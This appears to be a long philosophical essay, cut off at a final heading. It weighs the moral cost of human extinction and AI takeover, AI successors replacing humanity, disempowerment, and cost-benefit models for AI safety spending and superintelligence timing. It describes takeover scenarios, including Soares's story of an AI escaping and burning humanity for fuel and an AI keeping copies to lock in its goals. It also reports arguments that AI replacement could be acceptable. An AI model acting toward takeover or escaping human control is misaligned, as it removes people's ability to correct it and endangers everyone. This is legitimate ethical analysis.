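Tarsney and Thomas ask what follows if value isn't a sum, contrary to the total view. They imagine 10 billion people, all at a welfare level of 1, and a choice between raising everyone to 2 and adding new people at 1.5. On the total view, adding people is better once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. On the average view, raising everyone to 2 is always better, because the average would stay below 1.5 even if we added 10^58 people. If the average view is right, the size of the future no longer seems important.

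But the example leaves out everyone our choice doesn't affect. Tarsney and Thomas call them the *background population*. This population could include people who have already died, animals, and aliens, if there are any.

Suppose there are 10^15 such beings, with an average welfare of 0.5. Raising the welfare of the 10 billion people from 1 to 2 then increases the overall average by only about 0.00001. Adding a trillion people at 1.5 increases it by about 0.001, a hundred times as much. As long as the new people are few compared with the background population, each adds roughly the same amount, so the average view behaves much like a sum. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background population grows, the average view comes to agree with a *critical-level* view, which adds up how far each life is above or below a fixed level, in this case the background population's average welfare. They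 prove similar results for several other theories on which value isn't a sum.

They also argue that the real background population is large compared with the number of people alive now and in the near future. At any moment in recent history there have been trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects. If these creatures count and their lives are mostly poor, the average view can make preventing extinction very important.

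This reply is limited because the average still has a ceiling. In the example with 10^15 beings, adding people at 1.5 can't raise the average by more than about 1, however many are added. That is 100,000 times the gain from helping the people alive, but on the total view the gain can grow without limit. The answer also depends on beings we can't affect. If aliens turned out to be numerous and happier than our descendants would be, preventing extinction would lower the average. Anyone who thinks it absurd for the welfare of ancient Egyptians to affect whether we should have children will object to this for the same reason.

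### What we may ask of the living

Even if preventing extinction does the most good, it doesn't follow that people must give up other things for it. Contractualists compare people's claims one at a time. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $4,000 spent on AI safety reduces the chance of catastrophe by about one in 25 billion, and no single person gains more than that. The same money spent on bednets saves a child. Even if that child could have been any of a thousand, each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being saved, which gives each a far stronger claim than anyone who benefits from the AI work.

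Greaves and MacAskill reply that this way of comparing claims would rule out too much. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could hardly have changed any particular person's prospects, yet he may have had a duty to fight. The same goes for voting and cutting carbon emissions. But they acknowledge that none of these cases involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. That is the choice contractualists object to, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

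The conflict between helping future people and helping those alive today may be smaller than it looks, though. If the catastrophe would kill 8.2 billion people, reducing its probability by one in 25 billion saves about a third of a life, counting only people alive today. That is about a third as good as spending the money on bednets. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% instead of the cautious 0.1%, and the money prevented the same share of catastrophes, it would be about three times as good as bednets. This won't satisfy a contractualist who refuses to add up small risks, but it should reassure people whose main worry is that longtermists neglect the present.

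Greaves and MacAskill move from what would be best to what we ought to do by arguing that we ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal cost is fairly small and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021), in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, similarly conclude that we are morally required to help because the benefits are so large and the costs comparatively small. In *Staking our future*, Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting this kind of principle. He also uses the non-identity problem to question whether we have a duty to improve the far future, even if doing so would be best.

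*In defense of stakes sensitivity* argues that the principle is extremely modest, since even moderate opponents of consequentialism allow high enough stakes to override the most serious constraints. This helps the case for a duty to donate or to change careers. But it also worsens the problem that, with 10^24 lives at stake, it is hard to see how any constraint would still hold, even the one against killing innocent people.

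Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument justifies atrocities. They think the most serious moral constraints may be absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good. If the first point is right, there are things we may not do even to save an astronomical number of future lives, so the long-run future doesn't settle every choice. The second is probably true of nearly all decisions today, but a government might believe that only a war that killed millions could stop a rival from building an AI system that would kill everyone.

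## If AI systems carry on after humans

Unlike an asteroid, which would leave no one to build anything afterwards, AI systems that killed everyone might go on to run factories, do research and settle other planets. If they did, the size of the loss would depend on what the long future that followed was worth.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, thinks many effective altruists overlook the possibility that AI systems could carry on after humans. They want to delay AI because, like Bostrom, they believe that even a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth a long delay. Bostrom compares a universe full of happy lives with an empty one, but after an AI takeover, a civilisation of AI systems might span galaxies. Impartial utilitarians count wellbeing equally whoever has it, so they have no more reason to prefer human wellbeing to a machine's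 than French wellbeing to Italian. Barnett concludes that they can't simply assume an AI takeover would destroy all future value.

He still considers extinction a devastating tragedy, because everyone alive would die. But he thinks those deaths would be the main loss, and that the change would otherwise resemble the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. He suspects that people who think it far worse are valuing the human species as a category, much as a nationalist might put the nation above the people who live in it. His view also affects how fast he thinks we should develop AI, since faster progress might save people alive today.

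Barnett supports this with a choice between two futures. In one, everyone now alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to choose the first, and he is probably right. But people now alive also get 98 more years and far better lives in the first future, so the choice only tests whether preserving humanity matters more than those benefits. A fairer test would give people a century of utopia in both futures, followed by aliens in one and more humans in the other. Anyone who would give up even a year of utopia to have humans come next places some value on preserving the species.

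The comparison with generations fits some pathways better than others. If births stopped and AI systems slowly took over from people who lived out their lives, the change would be fairly close to one generation succeeding another. A massacre would be very different, as Barnett would agree. Critics add that children share most of their parents' values, while AI systems might share hardly any. Barnett replies that AI systems learn from what humans have written, so they may be less alien than critics suggest.

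An asteroid that killed all humans might not leave the universe empty either. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill says if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If that didn't happen, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If each chance is 50%, our region stays empty a quarter of the time. So if these other civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

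### Who counts as human

Some definitions of humanity include artificial successors, so humanity in that sense could survive the death of every human being. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one that would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. An AI system built on Earth might count as such life. If it did, killing every human would not meet the first part of the definition, and would meet the second only if the AI's future was drastically worse than it could have been.

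Torres points out that on definitions like these, an AI system that killed everyone and took our place would have committed something more like genocide than omnicide. Two people who agree that we must avoid human extinction may therefore mean different things by it. One wants human grandchildren, while the other might be happy for machines to replace us and might even be helping to build them. If both signed a treaty against causing human extinction, they could later disagree about whether someone had broken it. The biological definition avoids this problem because it lets us say that humanity has ended and then ask separately what its successors are worth.

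Some influential people have said they might welcome such successors. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asked an audience to consider whether it would be so bad if AI systems took over and killed us all, and called it arrogant to think our form of life should last for ever. According to the *New York Times*, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

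### Why the successors might be worth little

Yudkowsky and Soares quote both men on their book's website, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* They answer that they do care about other minds, including minds that run on transistors, and that humanity should build superintelligent AI one day. But they think that if people rush to build it, the result will be terrible even to someone with no special preference for humans.

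One reason is that the AI systems might not be conscious. Barnett thinks they probably will have complex preferences, because companies will want AI that can act on its own. He adds that if they had none, we would also have less reason to fear a takeover. But an AI system could pursue a goal without anything mattering to it. A chess program plays to win, and its opponent should treat it that way, but nobody thinks losing is bad for the program. A system might be good enough at pursuing its goals to kill everyone and still have no experiences. Barnett is sympathetic to the view that satisfying preferences is what matters, so he might value the system's goals anyway, but people who think only experiences matter would not.

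Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a conscious AI would want to fill the universe with happy minds. Soares illustrates this with a story in which engineers reassure themselves that their system's values will be complex. The system escapes, burns humanity and several young alien civilisations for fuel, and fills many galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets look vaguely human and no two ever speak the same lines, so the result is complex, but nobody is watching because the AI had no feelings and long ago took itself apart to save resources.

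Barnett would answer that nobody has shown this to be more likely than a wonderful AI civilisation, and that we should suspend judgement until someone does. The uncertainty doesn't seem quite symmetrical, though. Most possible goals involve nobody's wellbeing, and a mind chosen at random would probably produce very little of it. But developers don't choose minds at random, and a system that has learned from human writing might pick up some human concerns. The answer therefore depends mostly on how training shapes an AI system's goals, which philosophy can't settle.

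Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that someone who values variety shouldn't want such a mind in charge. Most possible minds don't care about variety, and one with overwhelming power would probably prevent any other minds from arising.

Finally, they say that wiping out humanity would be a tragedy in its own right. We may not kill a family to give their house to a happier one, and it is hard to see why killing 8.2 billion people would be different. This objection is to the act itself, so it would stand even if the successors were conscious and flourishing, but we can't use it to judge how much of the future's value would remain.

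### Choosing to be replaced

Replacing humanity doesn't have to involve killing anyone. Shiller (2017) argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that once we can create artificial people whose lives are much better than ours, we should let our species die out and leave the world's resources to them. He assumes that we will be able to give artificial minds every trait that matters morally, such as consciousness, creativity and the ability to love. He also assumes we can fairly easily leave out human flaws such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.

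Shiller rules out forcing anyone to accept this. People would keep the right to have children, and humanity could dwindle over several generations. He thinks the last humans wouldn't have to be lonely, because their artificial descendants would keep them company. Danaher suggests in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such descendants could even make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. If he is right, Scheffler's infertility scenario would be much less bleak in a world with artificial children.

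Shiller's main premise is that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who they are. He defends it by pointing out that most of us object to a policy like Parfit's cheap energy because it leads to worse lives, even though it makes no particular person worse off. If the quality of future lives gives us a reason not to cause harm, Shiller says, it also gives us a reason to provide benefits.

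Shiller's argument doesn't assume that it is a loss if people are never born. Like Clare, we would be choosing which people will exist, not whether any will. The argument could therefore persuade someone who rejects Parfit's reasons for thinking extinction so bad. It won't persuade anyone with a narrow person-affecting view, because nobody is worse off if we keep having human children.

Critics might prefer improving humans to replacing them. Shiller replies that starting afresh will probably be easier than repairing bodies that did not evolve to be repaired, and that humans need a lot of land and food. He thinks we could keep a few small communities of humans if they add something valuable to the world's diversity.

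The least convincing part of Shiller's argument is the claim that we would lose little by being replaced. Many people want children more than almost anything else, and an artificial child might not feel the same to them. Shiller can reply that these people are free to have human children, but if enough of them do, humanity won't die out. He accepts that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. They could deny that machines can have minds or that we owe much to future generations, or they could find something irreplaceable in humans.

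Even someone who accepts everything Shiller says should probably fear an AI takeover. He imagines people designing successors to have good lives and freely choosing to make room for them. After a takeover, our successors would be AIs that nobody had chosen, and whose designers might not have considered their wellbeing.

### Whether attachment to humanity is a bias

Shiller compares our attachment to our own species with favouring one's own sex or race. Barnett suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments and seeing whether they still sound reasonable.

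Wanting something to survive is different from thinking that other things matter less. Someone who loves Welsh may be very sad if nobody speaks it in 2200, and may spend years teaching it, without believing that English speakers' pain counts for less. She would be biased if she let someone drown because they spoke English. Likewise, we can want there to be humans in a thousand years and still count a conscious machine's suffering as fully as our own. Scheffler's point that valuing something involves wanting it to last applies to humanity as much as to a language.

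Barnett's argument does show that this attachment to humanity can't support longtermists' astronomical estimates of the value at stake in human extinction. The attachment doesn't become a million times stronger when we learn that the galaxy has room for a million times more people. Those estimates come from adding up wellbeing impartially, and an impartial sum has to include any wellbeing AI systems have. So people who rely on the estimates need to argue, not just assume, that AI successors would produce less value than humans.

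### How much of the future would be lost

Suppose *p* is the probability that the successors have moral standing, meaning that their lives can go well or badly in a way that matters for its own sake. Suppose also that their future is worth a fraction *k* of a human-led future if they have moral standing, and nothing if they don't. The expected fraction of the future's value that survives is then *pk*, so the expected loss is 1 − *pk*.

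| | *k* = 2 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p* = 0.9 | −80% | 10% | 55% | 91% | 190% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 150% |
| *p* = 0.1 | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 110% |

Someone who thinks the successors have a 50% chance of having moral standing, and would do half as well as us if they had it, should expect to lose three-quarters of the future's value. A loss above 100% means the AI civilisation would be worse than an empty universe, for example because it ran on the labour of miserable digital minds. A negative loss means the successors would do better than we would have, as Shiller hopes. The table leaves out the deaths of the people alive at the time.

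A small chance of a terrible future can greatly reduce the average value of *k*. In a note to *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill estimates that suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as happiness. Suppose successors with standing have a 90% chance of doing half as well as humans and a 10% chance of suffering as much as humans would have been happy. If suffering counts four times as much, *k* is −4 in the second case, and the average is 0.45 − 0.4, or 0.05. If it counts ten times as much, the average is −0.55, and it would be better if nobody came after us.

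On the total view, and with Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, Barnett's conclusion that the killing would be the central loss holds only if *pk* is within about one part in a million of 1. Losing even 10% of that future would mean losing 10^15 lives, about 120,000 times as many as the 8.2 billion people killed. If *pk* were 1.01, the total view would imply that the massacre had made the world better, because the successors' extra wellbeing would far outweigh the deaths. Few people who find Barnett's argument attractive would accept that implication.

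Barnett's conclusion is much more secure if the human future would have been short. With Thorstad's constant risk of 20% a century, we can expect about 4,100 billion more life-years, and people alive today would live 328 billion of them. The deaths are then the larger loss whenever *pk* is above about 0.91. They are also the larger loss at a discount rate of 3%, even if the successors are worth nothing. Barnett himself gives special weight to people alive now and is impartial only about those who come later, which is another way to reach his conclusion.

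The formula also assumes that a human-led future would be worth the same whether or not machines can be conscious. Longtermists who rely on the largest estimates can't assume this, because almost all the lives they count are digital minds. In the figures that Greaves and MacAskill use, settling the Milky Way allows 10^36 lives without digital minds and 10^45 with them. If machines can't be conscious, the successors are worth nothing, but we lose only 10^36 lives. If they can, a billion times as much is at stake, and the successors may provide a fraction *k* of it. The second case dominates the average, so the expected loss is close to 1 − *k*. A general doubt about machine consciousness therefore does little to support the view that takeover would be an astronomical loss, while a doubt about whether these particular AI systems would be conscious supports it more.

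AI systems could also prevent anyone else from replacing us. On MacAskill's illustrative numbers, an asteroid destroys only a quarter of the expected value, because other species or aliens would produce the rest. AI systems that spread through the galaxy might use up the resources those civilisations needed. If so, extinction by AI would be worse for the long-term future than extinction by asteroid unless *pk* was more than 0.75. Barnett is right that the two kinds of extinction differ, but extinction by AI could easily be the worse one.

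### If humans survive without control

AI systems might take control permanently and let people live. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) counts this as an existential catastrophe if the systems conserve humans as we conserve giant pandas but otherwise create a future of almost no value.

How much we would lose by being confined to Earth under AI rule depends on what we would have done if free. In the figures that Greaves and MacAskill use, humans who stay on Earth for a million years have 10^14 future lives. If we would have stayed on Earth anyway, we need not lose any of those lives. If we would have settled the Solar System and had 10^27, we would keep only one ten-trillionth of them. On the total view, the difference between a comfortable captivity and extinction would then be tiny compared with what we would lose in either case.

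To compare disempowerment with extinction, let *h* be the value of the surviving humans' future, again as a fraction of the value of a human-led future. The loss from disempowerment is then 1 − *pk* − *h*. If the AI systems would build the same civilisation whether or not they spared us, disempowerment is worse than extinction only if *h* is negative, meaning that people's lives are on balance not worth living. That could happen if people lived like the cattle in Kulveit and colleagues' comparison. If their lives were merely dull, it would be better for them to survive.

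Another reason to prefer survival is that survivors might one day regain control, which would be impossible after extinction. MacAskill gives good reasons to fear that the loss of control would be permanent. An AI system doesn't age, can keep copies of itself in many places, and can reload its original version to check that later ones haven't changed their goals. But if people had even a 1% chance of regaining control, and with it most of the future they would have had, that would add nearly 0.01 to *h*, which is enormous compared with the alternative of one ten-trillionth.

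The total view can still rank disempowerment below extinction if the AI systems in the two cases are different. Suppose that in one world AI systems kill everyone and then build a flourishing civilisation worth 90% of what ours would have been. In another, unconscious systems take over peacefully, keep 8.2 billion people in comfort, and turn the rest of the galaxy into something worthless. If the human-led future would have been vast, then on the total view the first world loses 10% of that future's value and the second loses nearly all of it, so the first ranks higher. Ranking the outcomes this way doesn't make the massacre permissible.

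For someone who counts only the people alive today, the second world is far better. Those people would lose 328 billion life-years in the massacre but none in the peaceful takeover, which might even lengthen their lives. They would still lose something in the takeover, since most people care about governing themselves and wouldn't want to depend on a system that might change how it treats them.

Not all other further-loss views lead to the same conclusion as the total view. If humanity is valuable for its own sake, as Frick thinks, survival without power preserves much of what extinction would destroy, even if we occupy little of the galaxy. But if the further loss is that the work of building a just society goes unfinished, people who can never govern themselves have already suffered most of that loss.

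Later generations make *h* hard to estimate. MacAskill expects that under a permanent dictatorship most people would support their rulers, because the rulers would have designed them to. Such people might be doing very well if a good life is a contented one, but badly, without ever knowing it, if a good life also requires making up one's own mind.

### Survival and the quality of the future

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that longtermists pay too little attention to how good the future will be if we survive. He calls avoiding catastrophe *Surviving* and improving the future that follows *Flourishing*. He counts both extinction and permanent disempowerment as failures to survive. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, he explains that his risk estimate covers all futures with almost no value.

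Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and that if we do, the future will be 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Removing the 20% risk would gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making the future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising the quality from 10% to 12.5% would gain as much as removing the risk.

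MacAskill doesn't conclude that quality should come first, because it may be much harder to improve. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 10%. MacAskill thinks that Forethought's "common-sense utopia", with a hundred billion happy, free people and little suffering among animals or machines, might fall far short of the best future. Someone who thinks it would be nearly as good as the best, and that survivors would probably achieve it, might put the quality at 90%. Removing the risk would then gain 18%, and perfecting the future only 8%.

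The sum also assumes that a future under AI control would be worth almost nothing. But in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill says that an AI takeover would probably lead to an AI civilisation, so the takeover is bad for the long run only if that civilisation would be worse than ours. He adds that people who think we can't predict the quality of human futures shouldn't be so confident about the quality of an AI future. A note in *Better Futures* allows that AI systems could run a near-best future if they worked out what was morally right and wanted to do it.

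If all of the 20% risk came from AI takeover, and AI futures were worth half as much as human ones, preventing takeover would gain 1% of the best feasible value instead of 2%. We could gain the same 1% by making the AI systems' future as good as ours, even if takeover stayed just as likely. One way to do this might be to train AI systems to care about the wellbeing of other minds, in case people lose control of them, though this wouldn't help the people a takeover killed.

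Forethought gives an example in which reducing the risk of extinction makes the future worse. In it, new bioweapons create a 1% chance that terrorists will kill everyone this century. A strong world government could remove that risk, but it would be more authoritarian and would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasted. Someone who cares about the long run should reject the government, because the expected value of the future is 95% of its potential with the government and 99% without it. Someone who counts only people alive today would compare 82 million expected deaths with some loss of freedom, and might well choose the government.

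## Cost-benefit calculations of extinction risk from AI

A government that cares only about the people alive today still has a strong reason to prevent extinction, because most of the ways it could happen would kill them. But it has to decide how much of their money to spend on prevention, and how long to keep them waiting for AI that might cure their diseases. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate both. Much of this work gives future generations no weight, and the results change dramatically when they are given some.

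### What a small risk of death is worth

Officials put a price on safety whenever they decide whether a road junction is worth rebuilding. In the United States they use the *value of a statistical life*, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, though this doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for that sum.

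Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, write that researchers can learn what people will pay to reduce their risk of death by asking them, or by looking at how much they spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for servicing nuclear reactors or flying new planes. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

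These figures come from people's choices about risks that others would survive. A woman who pays for extra airbags wants to avoid her own death, and she expects her children and her city to carry on if the airbags fail. We can't infer from her choice how much she would mind the end of humanity. If we use it to value preventing extinction, we treat extinction as 8.2 billion separate deaths.

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because dying of cancer is usually more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley think the same should apply to deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic.

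### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies these values to AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. People could afford a good part of that, because the money would protect decades of remaining life and they could spread the cost over ten or twenty years. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

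In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it does no more good than another dollar of consumption. The best share of income to spend, *s*, then satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

Here η, the effectiveness of spending, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is δ, and *V* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, *V* is about 180. Jones starts with an effectiveness of 0.01, so 1% more spending would reduce a 1% risk to 0.9999%. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of GDP on the problem even if spending is this ineffective.

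This is only a rough estimate, because effectiveness and risk both change as people spend more. For a full solution, Jones uses these baseline values:

| Assumption | Baseline |
| --- | --- |
| Risk of extinction if people spend nothing | 1% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | Half |
| Share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove | Half |
| Value of the rest of a person's life | 180 years of consumption |
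| Time until the danger arrives | 10 years |
| Discount rate | 1% a year |
| Weight of future generations | Zero |

The best share to spend on reducing the risk is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money could remove only a fifth of the risk. If the initial risk is only 0.1%, people should spend nothing on reducing it, because even the first dollar would do more good as consumption.

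Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0% to 2% and most of the other assumptions over wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%.

To give future people some weight, Jones adds one generation as large as the present population. He values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, since they would have a whole life ahead of them. This raises the baseline share from 15.8% to 29.5%, and the average across simulations from 8.1% to 18.4%. Jones stops at one generation, but if we solve his equation for more, the share is about 49% for ten generations, 68% for a hundred, and 99% for a million.

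The weight we give to future people also determines which pathways seem worth preventing. If future people count for nothing, a 1% risk that AI kills 99% of people justifies almost as much spending as a 1% risk that it kills everyone. A 1% risk that AI painlessly sterilises everyone would then justify only what people would pay to keep the ability to have children and to avoid a lonelier old age.

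Slow pathways also look less serious in Jones's calculation. Jones reduces the value of a life when the danger is further away, because someone with forty years left today will have only twenty left in twenty years. The calculation leaves out children born in the meantime, although AI might kill them too.

The least certain part of the calculation is how much spending would reduce the risk. With GDP of about $85,000 per person, 15.8% of GDP is roughly $4.5 trillion a year in the United States alone, and it is hard to see how AI safety researchers could usefully spend that much. Jones's result supports the claim that current spending is too low more strongly than it supports any particular figure.

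### Prevention without longtermism

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with a list of specific projects. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of under 9 billion. The average American therefore has about a 1% risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

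Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They think it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

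Shulman and Thornley chose these figures to be cautious. They think the package is more likely to cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. But the size of the cut is a judgement that nobody can check. On the cautious figures, the package would fail the cost-benefit test if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

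The package would cost about $40 billion a year, or 0.14% of US GDP, which is less than a hundredth of Jones's 15.8%. Yet Shulman and Thornley expect that sum to reduce risk roughly twenty times as much as it would under Jones's baseline, though their package covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. The spending figures differ because Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package is worth its price, while Jones asks how much to spend before another dollar is no longer worthwhile.

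They also argue that governments shouldn't rely on the longtermist case for preventing extinction. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, a government should accept enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from everyone else. Voters would not put up with this for long. Similarly, adding a million generations to Jones's equation raises the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk to 99%.

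Shulman and Thornley think a government would gain little extra safety by going that far anyway, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify funding the best projects, and later projects would have less risk left to remove. They illustrate this with a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to existential catastrophe, which gives a combined risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but then halving the other removes only 0.25 more.

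The two approaches still lead to different priorities. Ord puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5% over a century, but the existential risk from it at only 0.1%. Someone trying to prevent deaths will therefore care much more about nuclear war than someone trying to prevent the end of humanity. Refuges where a few people could survive and rebuild would save hardly anyone alive today, so they matter much more to someone trying to prevent the end of humanity. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should pay for refuges if citizens want them. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would raise about $1.65 billion a year. On the total view, this is an odd way to value future lives, because their value would depend entirely on how much people alive now care about them.

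Their argument works best for measures that cost only money. If the main way to make AI safer is to delay it, people alive today may lose years of life, and the policies longtermists want might then fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers delaying superintelligent AI. He too counts only existing people, but he assumes that such AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the decision to a patient's choice about risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive will die eventually without some medical breakthrough.

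In his simplest case, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

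(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. At exactly 97%, people can expect 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years.

The result depends on the huge gain in lifespan. If success would give people only 20 more years, the threshold would be 33%. A 3% annual discount rate also lowers the threshold, to about 44%, because an expected 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18.

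These figures are for a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research reduces the risk each year, people can gain by waiting, but about 2.5% of them die each year while they wait. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%.

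The table applies his model to a risk that starts at 50%. The column for the risk at launch assumes no discounting.

| Yearly cut in risk | Best wait, no discounting | Risk at launch | Best wait, 3% discount rate | Best wait, 3% discount rate and life twice as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | None |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 15.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
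| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

Without discounting, the best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, too many people die during the wait for too little reduction in risk, and if it is very fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch. Discounting lengthens the wait because it removes most of the value of the extra centuries of life but hardly any of the value of the next few years. If success would also make life twice as good, people have more to gain by launching sooner, but this effect is limited. If risk falls by 10% each year and the discount rate is 3%, people should still wait more than three years even if life afterwards would be a thousand times better.

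Bostrom also allows for the possibility that each extra year of life matters less as people get more of them. Few people, for example, would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. Accounting for this makes him somewhat more cautious but doesn't change the general pattern.

In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore often favours developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before fully deploying it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so the best launch date for them is generally earlier than for people who are young and comfortable.

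Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes future generations, for later work. In "Astronomical Waste", he accepted delays of millions of years for a small gain in safety on that basis.

Much of the difference comes from the risk of waiting. People alive today face a 2.5% risk of death for each year of waiting, while for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, the only risk is that something else ends humanity first. Suppose that this risk is 0.1% a year and that a successful launch would remove it. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then by the same formula it is best to wait until it is just under 1%, which takes about 38 years instead of nine. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also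 weighs the risk of launching against the background dangers of waiting. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks.

### Why Jones and Bostrom seem to disagree

Jones and Bostrom both leave future generations out of their calculations, but they reach different conclusions because they ask different questions. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will build AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He concludes that far more effort should go into safety. Bostrom asks how many deaths from ordinary causes people should accept while they wait to build it, and he accepts risks that would horrify most people.

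In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting for the benefits of AI. If AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but doesn't help people live longer, that risk is 4.9% on his middle assumption about how quickly extra income loses its value. Even infinite consumption would raise it to only 7.1%, because rich people gain little from more money. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. Longer lives make such a difference because they are, in Jones's words, "in the same units" as the risk of death.

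Bostrom assumes a much larger gain in lifespan, so he accepts a much larger risk. But the same assumption strengthens the case for spending on safety, because people would lose more if the launch failed. If success made the rest of people's lives worth ten times as much, the best share of GDP to spend on safety in Jones's 2025 model would rise from 15.8% to about 40%. Someone who counts only existing people could therefore think that we should spend heavily on safety and that we shouldn't wait very long. These aims would conflict only if the money took years to have an effect.

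### Is a gamble the same as a massacre?

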